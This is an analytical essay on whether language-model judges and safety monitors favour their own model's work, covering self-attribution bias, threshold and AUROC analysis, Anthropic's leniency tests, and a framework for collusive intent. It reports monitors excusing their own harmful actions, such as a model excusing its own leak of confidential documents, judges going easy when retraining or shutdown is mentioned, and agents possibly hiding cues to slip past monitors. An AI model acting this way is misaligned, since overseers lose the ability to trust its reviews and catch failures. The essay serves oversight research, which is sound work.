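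Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a part, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference. But a model could play a ChatGPT that considers itself neutral and still prefers ChatGPT. In either case, the preference depended on the name in the instructions, not on which model was judging. It also didn't depend on recognising any writing, because neither model had written the material.

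This makes the results of swapping the labels on the news summaries harder to interpret. GPT-4's instructions in that experiment described it as a helpful assistant and a news-article summariser, but not as GPT-4. It may have favoured the summary labelled with GPT-4's name because it identified the name as its own, or because it had learned that GPT-4 is good.

### Revealing names in a medical study

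*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found clear self-preference in blind judging and slightly less when the judges saw names, almost the reverse of the story experiment. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written which.

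The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares where different judges place the same answer:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, with 1 as the best, and $J$ is the number of judges. If the seven outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is 4 − 2 = 2 places. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing well does not in itself increase a model's measured bias.

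The average bias was 1.22 places, and it was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same (1.26 places) on a sample of questions where the judges ranked answers without a list of criteria.

Erratic judging can look like self-preference even when the answer is held fixed. A judge that ranks eight answers at random gives each an average place of 4.5. If its own answers deserve seventh place, it will seem to favour them by 2.5 places. This could explain some of the bias in the two Qwen models, whose answers had the worst average places, 6.5 and 7.0.

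It can't account for how GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers. Sol placed them above 89.5% of the competing answers, for an average place of 1.7, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. Random ranking would have put them near the middle. Sol may have different standards from the other judges, and its rankings could even be right. The physicians' review that would settle this is not yet complete.

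For 200 of the questions, the judges ranked the answers again with each author's name visible. The average bias fell by 0.094 places (95% interval from 0.040 to 0.148), from 1.24 to 1.15. After correction for multiple tests, the decrease was statistically significant for only one judge, Claude Opus 5. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from features such as style, formatting and habits of reasoning, and that hiding names does little to prevent it.

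The conflict with the story experiment may be smaller than it looks. "Your own selection" tells a judge that the work is its own, but "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge knows it is GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions cast each judge as an expert US physician, and the study doesn't report checking whether the judges knew their own names.

This measure would also make the effect of reputation hard to detect. If the name "Claude Opus 5" moved an answer up one place with every judge, including Opus itself, both terms in the formula would fall by one and the bias would stay the same. So the names could have changed the rankings a lot without changing the measured bias. A shared view of which models are best might also bring the judges' rankings closer together, which would fit the small decrease.

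The medical study also used only correct labels. A judge that had already recognised its own answers would learn little from those labels, so the result is only weak evidence against recognition. Putting Sol's name on another model's answer would be a better test.

The tasks also differ in how much a judge can check. A medical answer contains claims the judge can verify, while a list of 20 story constraints gives it little to judge by besides the label. A label may matter most when the question is vague. In the blog-post experiment, false labels shifted choices of the best post by up to 50 percentage points but shifted separate quality ratings by no more than 12.

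### From a label to an unaided judgment

A judge's response to a label shows what it does with information about authorship. It doesn't show that the judge works out authorship when nobody supplies it. How much a label effect could contribute to blind self-preference depends on how well the judge can tell its own work from others':

$$\text{blind advantage} = L\,(h - f)$$

Here $L$ is the label effect, $h$ is the share of the judge's own texts that it identifies as its own, and $f$ is the share of other authors' texts that it wrongly identifies as its own. The difference $h - f$ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* reports balanced accuracies for single texts of 54.0% on average and 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. At those accuracies, a label effect of 0.43 points would produce a blind advantage of only 0.03 points for the average judge and 0.10 for Opus.

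These figures are rough because they combine different models and tasks. They also assume that a judge guesses who wrote the text while grading, unprompted, and treats its guess like a label. If it never guesses, the advantage from this source is zero, however strongly it reacts to labels. A large blind preference like Sol's would need another cause, or much better recognition than most tests have found.

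Removing names therefore solves only part of the problem. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) recommends doing so in debates between models, and uses "identity bias" to cover both a model's deference to others and its attachment to its own answers. Anonymity removes the label's effect, but the medical judges saw no names and still favoured their own answers by more than one place.

Some systems are designed to give the judge the author's identity. In self-refinement, a model critiques and revises its own draft. The prompt may identify the draft as the model's own, and the draft's position in the conversation might also indicate this. The judge then doesn't need to infer authorship, so $h$ is 1, $f$ is 0, and the full label effect applies.

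## Does self-preference predict that a monitor will miss its own model's failures?

Some developers also have a model check the safety of its own work within one conversation. For example, a coding agent writes a change to a program, and the developer then asks the same agent whether the change is safe to merge. If the agent goes easy on its own work, bad changes get through, even if the agent isn't trying to achieve anything by being lenient. Whether the developer can correct for this depends on the form the leniency takes.

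### A uniform shift or a lost ability

Suppose a monitor gives each action a risk score from 0 to 10, and the developer blocks any action that scores 6 or more. The table shows invented scores that one strict monitor and two lenient ones give to the same ten actions.

| Monitor | Five bad actions | Five good actions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 1.00 |
| Lenient towards everything | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
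| Lenient towards some bad actions | 10, 9, 8, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 0.68 |

Both lenient monitors let two bad actions through. If the monitor is lenient towards everything, the developer can lower the threshold from 6 to 4, which blocks all five bad actions and no good ones. If it is lenient only towards some bad actions, no threshold separates the bad actions from the good ones. Lowering the threshold to 3 blocks one more bad action but also three good ones, and blocking the last bad action requires blocking everything.

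AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a monitor separates bad from good. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad action gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_B\, n_G} \sum_{b}\sum_{g} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_b > s_g] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_b = s_g] \right)$$

Here $s_b$ and $s_g$ are the scores of a bad and a good action, and $n_B$ and $n_G$ are the numbers of each. Five bad and five good actions make 25 pairs. In the last row, the bad actions' scores of 10, 9 and 8 are each higher than all five good actions' scores, the 3 is higher than two of them, and the 1 is higher than none, so the AUROC is 17/25 = 0.68. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting two points from every score doesn't change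 it.

A new threshold helps only if the developer knows that the old one is wrong, and finding that out requires testing the monitor on its own model's actions. A monitor that watches several models may also need a separate threshold for its own model.

### Rating an action in the model's own turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

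Two of the study's main settings involve code. In one, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works, then rated how correct the patches were. In the other, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like notes from a maintainer and encouraged insecure practices. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked it to rate each patch's security risk or decide whether to approve it.

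The two computer-use settings are text simulations. One has 200 scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, with actions that the monitoring models did not generate. In the other, an AI assistant under threat of replacement handles a company's emails and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The researchers varied where the action appeared. In the baseline, a user presented it in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

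The experiments also varied where the action came from. An on-policy action comes from the monitoring model itself, and an off-policy action comes from another model or a person. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of off-policy examples, even if the monitor will judge its own actions in use.

The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on the coding patches was 0.99 off-policy in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. On-policy, it fell to 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the previous turn. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 rates a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 pair in 100, compared with about 11 in 100 at 0.89. Self-attribution raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones, so changing the threshold can't fully correct for it.

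The paper is inconsistent about what these figures compare. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor in both conditions, but the caption of the figure it cites describes GPT-5 rating its own patches on-policy and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches off-policy. The difference may arise because Sonnet is the better monitor, if the caption is right, or because Sonnet's own patches were harder to judge than the other model's, if the text is right. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.99 as the on-policy score in the baseline format. Comparing against that score would be cleanest, because only the placement of the patch changes.

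The exact size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but other results support its direction. When models rated their own and one another's patches, ratings rose most when a model rated its own.

The security results are harder to interpret. In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. Every patch in that test was insecure, so the test didn't measure whether the monitor would have been just as lenient towards safe patches. If it would, a stricter approval rule could solve the problem.

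Adjusting the threshold cannot correct some of the computer-use results. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak was its own action. A threshold that blocked actions with a score of 0 would block every action. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

Off-policy tests can hide the problem or even suggest the opposite. When ten models judged essays they had not written, implying that the judge was the author made seven of them harsher on average, by as much as 2.4 points out of ten for Gemma 3 27B. A developer who tested only on those essays would conclude that most of these models are strict with themselves.

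### Recognition, shared errors or commitment?

Shared errors can't explain why the placement of a patch matters, because a model that misunderstands a bug should misunderstand it wherever the patch appears. The reported baseline AUROC for a monitor's own patches was 0.99, so shared errors can have had little effect on this dataset. They may matter more on harder tasks, where correlated errors of the kind detected by measures such as CAPA could lower the baseline too.

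Recognition alone has the same difficulty, since a monitor's own patch is equally recognisable when a user presents it. If the effect came from commitment to an earlier turn, the model would stand by whatever that turn contained, and another model's patch should also benefit from being placed there. But with off-policy patches the effect was often weak or absent.

The effect is therefore strongest when the action is in the model's own turn and the model generated it. Perhaps a model treats an action as its own if it appears in the model's turn and resembles something the model would have done. Lindsey's prefill experiments make this plausible, because models sometimes disowned inserted words that did not match their earlier intentions. A monitor might judge a patch in its turn afresh if it detected that it had not written the patch. It could detect this from the patch's style, its predictability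 or a mismatch with the model's plan, but Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated insecure code did not consistently change the bias.

Naming the author in the prompt had little effect. A monitor's average risk scores typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the monitor itself, another model or no author. This does not rule out a label effect as small as the 0.43 points that judges of story constraints showed on a seven-point scale.

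A separate monitor that reads the action in a new conversation matches the experiments' baseline condition, even if it runs the same model. The result is therefore good evidence about models that check themselves partway through a conversation, but much weaker evidence about one copy monitoring another. Moving the action to a new conversation is also the simplest remedy for the bias. Developers may still prefer follow-up questions because they are easy to set up and need less computation, since the model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. The experiments used short, simple prompts, so the size of the bias in long working sessions is unknown.

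### What extra misses cost

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are bad. An independent monitor misses 20% of the bad actions (10), and a monitor that runs the agent's own model misses 40% (20). The independent monitor also wrongly flags 2% of the 950 good actions (19).

How many good actions the same-model monitor has to flag to catch the 10 extra bad actions it misses depends on why it misses them. The table assumes that the risk scores of good and bad actions follow bell curves of equal width. The last column shows how many good actions each monitor flags once the developer sets its threshold so that it misses only 10 bad ones.

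| Monitor | Bad actions missed | Good actions flagged | Good actions flagged after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Same model, uniformly lenient | 20 | 4 | 19 |
| Same model, worse at telling good from bad | 20 | 19 | 68 |

A monitor that is equally lenient toward good and bad actions raises fewer false alarms and catches fewer bad actions, so adjusting its threshold makes it as good as the independent monitor. The monitor that has become worse at telling good actions from bad raises 49 more false alarms when its threshold is set to catch the same number of bad actions.

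Overall accuracy would be a misleading way to compare these monitors. The uniformly lenient monitor misses twice as many bad actions as the independent one, yet its accuracy is slightly higher, at about 97.6% compared with 97.1%.

Small changes in AUROC also matter when bad actions are rare. Under the same assumptions, the independent monitor has an AUROC of 0.98 and the less discerning one 0.95. If a monitor's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.89 and it still flagged 19 good actions, it would miss about 31 of the 50 bad ones instead of about 5.

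The 10 extra misses may not be due to self-preference. If the same-model monitor also misses 20 of 50 comparable bad actions by another model, it is equally poor at monitoring both. Whatever the cause, 20 bad actions still get past the developer's monitor.

A monitor that misses 40% of bad actions can still be worth having, because it stops the other 60%. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) tested self-monitoring on models that receive conflicting instructions and should follow the one with the highest priority. When checking for conflicts or violations was a separate, focused task, the best monitor cut failures to follow rules by 81% to 99% across three models. On GPT-5.3, it cut failures by 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to it. These reductions are relative to having no such monitor, so they don't show whether a different model would have caught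 more.

### Why preferences between summaries are a poor guide

Suppose a judge gives the same bonus to everything its own model produces. It will show strong self-preference when it compares news summaries, but it could be an excellent monitor once its threshold is adjusted. Another judge might excuse only its own model's worst actions. It could score 0.5 on the summaries, meaning no self-preference, because both summaries in a pair are usually acceptable and its leniency doesn't apply. Ranking the two judges by self-preference would wrongly favor the second as a monitor.

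A judge comparing two summaries also has to pick one, even if both are good or both are bad, while a monitor decides whether a single action is acceptable. A higher score changes the monitor's decision only if it moves the action across the threshold. If a judge raises its own summary's quality score from 7 to 8, the summary may win a close comparison, but a monitor that passes everything above 5 would have passed it at either score.

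A monitor can also miss failures without any self-preference if it shares a blind spot with the model it protects. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes one such blind spot, in which both rely on explicit wording as a sign of harm.

Preferences between summaries could still serve as a simple screening test if models with stronger self-preference also missed more of their own bad actions. Khullar and colleagues did not compare their monitors' ratings with preferences between summaries, so their study can't establish this link. Pombal and colleagues' overestimation rate is closer to what a developer needs because it measures how often a judge passes failed work. But a judge's record on failed programming tests may not carry over to leaked documents or planted vulnerabilities.

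### Developers' tests of leniency

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models in its safety audits, so leniency between them could distort the results. It has published several tests for such leniency in its system cards, the reports on testing that accompany its models. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it is concerned that Claude could collude with the model under test "intentionally or accidentally".

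Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the test. A weaker model generated records of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as expanding the agent's own permissions or misleading the user. The model under test then scored the safety of the agent's behaviour from 0 to 10. The prompt attributed each record to either Claude or another company's leading model, and leniency is the difference between the average scores under the two attributions. Anthropic ran four versions, with and without a reminder that the grader was Claude, and with and without room to reason.

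The results in the table come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier card covering Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model under test | Leniency when told that Claude was the author |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Measurable, especially with the reminder |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions |
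| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically significant |
| Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 points |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points |

These effects are small, and they have not grown consistently as models improved. Not every system card includes a test of self-preference, and the contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 list none.

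The test measures only how the stated author affects grading. The Mythos 5.1 card calls the effect "self-recognition bias", even though Anthropic deliberately used records from a model that was not under test so that graders could not recognise their own work. In Khullar's terms, the actions are off-policy and the attribution is explicit. She and her colleagues found little bias under those conditions.

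An average can also hide rare but serious failures. A difference of 0.1 points could come from the grader raising every score by 0.1, which would hardly matter, or from it raising 1 score in 100 from 0 to 10, which is closer to the reversals in the email simulation. Miss rates at the threshold Anthropic uses would distinguish the two cases.

This test would not detect shared standards either, because a grader that overlooks a problem will overlook it under both labels. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that because Anthropic's evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

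Another test in the Opus 4.8 card comes closer to self-monitoring. Anthropic placed flawed coding sessions in the model's own turns and asked it to summarise its work, to see whether it would mention problems such as failing tests. Opus 4.8 left out important problems in 3.7% of cases and Mythos Preview in 27.6%. Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions were off-policy, the condition in which Khullar's coding monitors did best.

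## When is self-preference evidence of collusive intent?

A developer can measure how many failures a monitor misses when it reviews an agent running the same model, without knowing why it misses them. But the reason matters for predicting what the monitor will miss later. A monitor that shares a blind spot with the agent will probably keep missing the same kinds of fault, while one that intends to help its copies succeed may pass whatever a copy most needs it to pass, including kinds of fault it always caught in testing.

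### The parts of collusive intent

Suppose a coding agent removes a login check from a program, and a second instance of the same model reviews the change. The reviewer has collusive intent if four things are true:

- It detects or assumes that a copy of itself wrote the change.
- It knows the change is bad.
- It passes the change because a copy wrote it, and would have rejected the same change from another author.
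- It does this towards an end, which is that the copy should succeed.

If any of these is missing, the reviewer isn't colluding. A reviewer that doesn't notice the missing check has made an honest mistake. One that wants the program to be insecure and would pass anyone's sabotage may be just as dangerous, but it isn't favouring a copy. One that goes easy on a copy's work with no goal in mind is biased, much as a teacher might be kinder to essays that sound like her own.

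Researchers can treat "knows" and "aim" as descriptions of behaviour, without making claims about a mind. The reviewer knows the change is bad if it reliably points out the missing check when it sees the same code in other circumstances. It has an aim if it passes the change only when doing so would help the copy. The test of knowledge is imperfect because a model that finds a fault in one conversation may miss it in another.

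The table shows how far each kind of result goes towards establishing the four parts.

| Result | Copy's authorship detected or assumed | Known to be bad | Passed because of authorship | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores its own text higher | No | No | No | No |
| Judge picks out its own text when asked | Yes, when asked | No | No | No |
| Judge prefers its own bad answers to other models' bad answers | No | No | Possibly | No |
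| Score changes when only the label changes | Supplied by the label | No | Yes, for stated authorship | No |
| Judge condemns an action in a new conversation but excuses it in its own turn | Implied by the conversation | Probably | Probably | No |
| Leniency depends on what the verdict will cause | No | No | No | Possibly |

Taking one part from each row would not make a sound case for collusive intent, because the results come from different models doing different tasks. A model that can recognise its own summaries when asked and reacts to labels on story ideas may do neither when it reviews code.

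### The case for concern

Panickssery and colleagues see reason to worry well before anyone has established all four parts. They argue that a model's ability to recognise its own text could affect many kinds of interaction between models, and that self-preference is only the effect they chose to measure. In one of their examples, a model that learns from the scores of a similar model could ignore the feedback and aim directly at whatever misunderstanding of the task the two models share. They argue that this could go on without limit, even if the two models exchange nothing but text.

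Other safety researchers use the phrase "collusive self-preference". They define collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents, and they count a judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one as an example. They worry that an agent could hide cues in its output that lead its monitor to overlook harmful actions. A judge that already responds to small features of its own wording would be susceptible to such cues. Nobody instructed these judges to favour themselves, and the researchers suggest that this simple tendency could become part of more complex deception.

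This broad definition is practical because a developer needs to know whether the monitor does its job, which is easier to observe than its motive. But "collusion" ordinarily implies a motive, so a reader may take the monitor's wrong answers as evidence of loyalty.

Some harmful self-preference doesn't fit even the broad definition. A judge that believes the Channel Tunnel opened in 1992 would give the same wrong date working alone, so its failure doesn't come from interacting with a copy.

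Panickssery and colleagues write that the link between self-recognition and self-preference should not raise safety concerns if it arises only because a model's own outputs are better.

### Innocent causes predict much of the same data

The main objection to treating self-preference as evidence of collusive intent is that a judge with no intention of helping its copies would often produce the same results. It may favor its own text because it finds the text more predictable, agrees with its conclusions, or is too weak a judge to see its flaws. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* warns that attempts to remove self-preference may be correcting noise instead, and acknowledges that even the self-preference that remains after its own control could come from other features of the experiments.

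American courts face a similar problem under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. They have to decide whether companies that behave alike have agreed to do so. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount Distributing* (1954), a suburban cinema in Baltimore accused film companies of conspiring to reserve new releases for downtown cinemas. A jury sided with the companies, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict because parallel behaviour does not conclusively prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), a case against telephone companies, the Court held that parallel conduct plus a bare assertion of conspiracy is not enough even to begin a case, because such conduct is just as consistent with independent decisions "prompted by common perceptions of the market". Both sides accepted that some parallel conduct would be enough to begin one, such as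 complex and unprecedented price changes that several competitors made at the same moment for no other apparent reason. Two instances of one model have far more in common than two telephone companies, so their similar behaviour is even weaker evidence of a conspiracy. The comparison is limited, though, because collusive intent doesn't require an agreement. Two copies could each be disposed to help the other without ever having communicated.

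### How much should a result change our minds?

Bayes' rule gives the probability of collusive intent $C$ after seeing some evidence $E$:

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E \mid C)\,P(C) + P(E \mid \text{not } C)\,(1 - P(C))}$$

$P(C)$ is the prior, or how likely collusive intent seemed beforehand. $P(E \mid C)$ is the chance of seeing the evidence if the judge has collusive intent, and $P(E \mid \text{not } C)$ is the chance if it doesn't.

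The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 of 1,000 judges have collusive intent, a prior of 5%. If 90% of those 50 show ordinary self-preference, and so do 60% of the other 950, then 45 judges with collusive intent and 570 without it show self-preference. A judge that shows self-preference therefore has a 45/615, or about 7%, chance of having collusive intent, which is only slightly above the prior.

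The table repeats the calculation for two stronger kinds of evidence and two other priors.

| Evidence | Chance if collusive | Chance if not | Result from 1% prior | From 5% prior | From 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw self-preference | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Excess after controls for quality and difficulty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| Leniency only towards its own model's work that it knows to be bad | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20% | 57% | 86% |

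The change depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 for raw self-preference, 4 for the excess and 25 for the selective leniency in the last row. Good controls raise this ratio mainly by making the result rarer among innocent judges.

The 0.9 for raw self-preference is probably too high, since favouring a copy's news summaries would do little to protect the copy. If collusive judges showed raw self-preference as often as other judges do, the ratio would be 1 and the result would not be evidence for or against collusive intent.

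Multiplying the three ratios together would raise a 5% prior to 89%, but it would count much of the same evidence twice. A judge that is lenient only towards its own known failures will usually also show an excess on those failures.

The 57% also depends on how often innocent judges show selective leniency. If 10% of them show it instead of 2%, the probability falls to 21%. A researcher arguing for collusive intent therefore has to spend most of their effort ruling out innocent explanations for the pattern.

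### Selective leniency

Suppose a judge knowingly passes faulty code from its own model, rejects equally faulty code from others, and treats everyone's good code alike. Most innocent explanations don't account well for this pattern. If the judge preferred predictable text, or its own work in general, it should also score its own good code higher. Shared mistakes don't explain why it passes a fault it knows about.

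But a judge that favors all of its own model's work equally can appear selectively lenient toward the bad work. Suppose it adds 1 to the log-odds of a pass for everything its own model wrote. Good code that it would have passed 98% of the time now passes 99% of the time, while bad code that it would have passed 10% of the time now passes 23% of the time. The increase is smaller for good code because its pass rate had almost no room to rise. Comparing changes in log-odds instead of percentages would show that both received the same bonus.

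The way researchers choose examples can also make a judge look collusive when it isn't. To find work that the judge knows is bad, researchers might show it faulty code without naming the author and keep whatever it rejects. If the judge rejects such code at random 70% of the time, it will pass 30% of the selected examples when it sees them again, whoever it thinks wrote them. Researchers would need to ask the judge about each example several times, and to select other models' work in the same way for comparison.

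The closest result so far comes from an email simulation by Khullar and her colleagues. Claude Opus 4 sometimes condemned a leak of confidential documents when judging it in a new conversation, but excused it when the leak was its own earlier action in the same conversation. The model could evidently recognize the risk. However, the original conversation also contained whatever had led it to leak the documents, and a model that continues a conversation may simply stay consistent with its earlier actions. The probability of this innocent explanation seems much higher than 2%. The model was also defending its own action rather than a copy's, so the result shows little about whether it would protect another instance.

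### Why a low average doesn't rule it out

A judge could collude and still have an average self-preference close to zero. Suppose it scores 1,000 of its own model's outputs on a scale from 0 to 10 and treats 990 of them fairly. The other 10 are serious failures that deserve a 2, but it gives each a 9. This adds 70 points in total, so the mean score rises by only 0.07.

That would be very hard to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and researchers compare the mean with that of 1,000 similar outputs by another model, the standard error of the difference is:

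$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{1000} + \frac{1.5^2}{1000}} \approx 0.067$$

The effect is about as large as the random error. In pairwise comparisons, the ten changed verdicts would raise the judge's preference for its own outputs by at most one percentage point. Yet a monitor that blocks every output scored below 6 would let all ten failures through. A judge that added half a point to every output's score would have an average bias seven times as large, but might let no serious failures through.

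To look for collusive intent, researchers should examine the judge's verdicts on its own model's known failures rather than its average self-preference score. An average near zero isn't suspicious in itself, but it is the wrong measurement. If the judge rejects all of 300 such failures, researchers can be about 95% confident that it passes fewer than 1% of failures of that kind. They learn less about failures that differ from the test cases, and nothing about a judge that suspects it is being tested and changes its verdicts as a result.

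A judge that shows no selective leniency in a test may still have collusive intent. Under the invented numbers, half of the collusive judges would show none in a given test, and finding none lowers the probability of collusive intent from 5% to about 3%.

### When judges know what is at stake

If a judge is lenient in order to help another model, its verdicts should depend on their consequences. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the stated consequences while keeping the text the same. They collected 1,520 responses, ranging from safe answers and refusals to plainly harmful answers, and asked three judges to mark each one safe or unsafe.

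The baseline instructions described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Of the other three versions, one added a warning that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, one added a warning that they would be permanently withdrawn, and one added a promise that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The largest effects were on borderline responses, which contained subtly harmful or misleading material. The table shows how often each judge marked these responses as unsafe on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help.

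| Judge | Baseline | Retraining | Withdrawal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Every judge became more lenient in every version, even though Llama-3.3-70B, a model from another developer, had written all of these responses. Sensitivity to consequences therefore isn't enough to show that a judge favours its copies.

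The experiment provides very little evidence about how the judges treat their own text, because the only responses written by any of the three judges were safe answers from Qwen2.5-72B. On HarmBench, Qwen wrongly marked 10.0% of these answers as unsafe in the baseline and 7.3% in each of the other versions, so its leniency made it more accurate. On WildGuard, the other safety dataset, its errors on its own answers rose slightly.

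The general trend towards leniency is also weaker than the borderline results suggest. Across both safety datasets, the judges became more lenient in 46 of 72 comparisons, stricter in 16 and were unchanged in 10, with an average shift towards leniency of about 1.6 percentage points. The paper's summary gives an average of about three points, which matches only the HarmBench results. All three versions share one baseline, so a judge that was unusually strict in the baseline run by chance would look more lenient in all three.

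Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter. They call the opposite result a paradox, and suggest that training has made models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. But a judge that wanted to help the other model would also be lenient in all three versions, because a high score helps that model in each one. Separating these explanations would require a version in which a high score harms the other model, for example because high-scoring models are withdrawn. A judge that wanted to help should then become stricter, while one that avoids conflict should stay lenient.

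Two other features of the instructions make the motive hard to infer. No version had an equally long but inconsequential sentence, so any official-sounding context might have had the same effect. The instructions also described what would happen to "models" with low scores without specifying which models, so they could be read as putting the judge's own future at stake.

The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it was considering the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal this bias. If that is right, a judge's failure to mention a motive is little evidence that it has none. But a count of zero is surprising, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful text. The search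 may not have worked as intended.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) summarises a study which found that models would inflate another model's scores to save it from shutdown. But the study's researchers defined this behaviour by its outcome and made no claim about motives.

### Changing one thing at a time

The explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing about a bad answer and keep everything else, including its quality, the same. The table shows whether each change should make the judge more lenient under each explanation.

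| Explanation | Judge's own model wrote it | Judge finds it more predictable | It agrees with the judge's beliefs | Label names the judge as author | A pass would help the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better text, or guessing | No | No | No | No | No |
| Taste for predictable text | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared standards | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recognition without an aim | If it can tell | If it takes this as a sign of authorship | If it takes this as a sign of authorship | If it believes the label | No |
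| General reaction to stakes | No | No | No | No | Yes, for any author |
| Collusive intent | If it can tell | If it takes this as a sign of authorship | If it takes this as a sign of authorship | If it believes the label | Yes, but only for its own model |

Recognition without an aim and collusive intent differ only in the last column, so an experiment that varies authorship, wording, beliefs or labels but not the stakes can't tell them apart, however large the effect. Varying only the stakes isn't enough to identify collusive intent either, because it differs from a general reaction to stakes in how the judge treats other authors.

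Real experiments also separate the explanations less cleanly than the table does, because synonym swaps, paraphrases and labels can each change more than one thing. Several explanations may be true of the same judge, so showing that it prefers predictable text doesn't rule out collusive intent.

The most informative experiment would therefore vary authorship and stakes together, using work that the judge knows to be bad. Let $p$ be the share of this work that the judge passes. The quantity of interest is:

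$$D = (p_{\text{own, helps}} - p_{\text{own, harms}}) - (p_{\text{other, helps}} - p_{\text{other, harms}})$$

The table gives invented pass rates for three judges. "Own" and "other" refer to whose work the judge believes it is checking, and "helps" and "harms" mean that a pass would help or harm the author.

| Judge | Own, pass helps | Own, pass harms | Other, pass helps | Other, pass harms | $D$ |
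|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, without an aim | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Lenient when the stakes are high for anyone | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0 points |
| Protects its copies | 35% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 23 points |

The biased judge passes its own bad work two and a half times as often as other models' bad work, but $D$ is zero because the judge does so whether or not a pass would help. A positive $D$ would be evidence for all four parts of collusive intent if the judge believed what it was told about the author and the consequences. Gupta and colleagues say they have not yet tested false attribution. They could calculate $D$ by adding it to their experiment, along with a version in which a high score harms the model.
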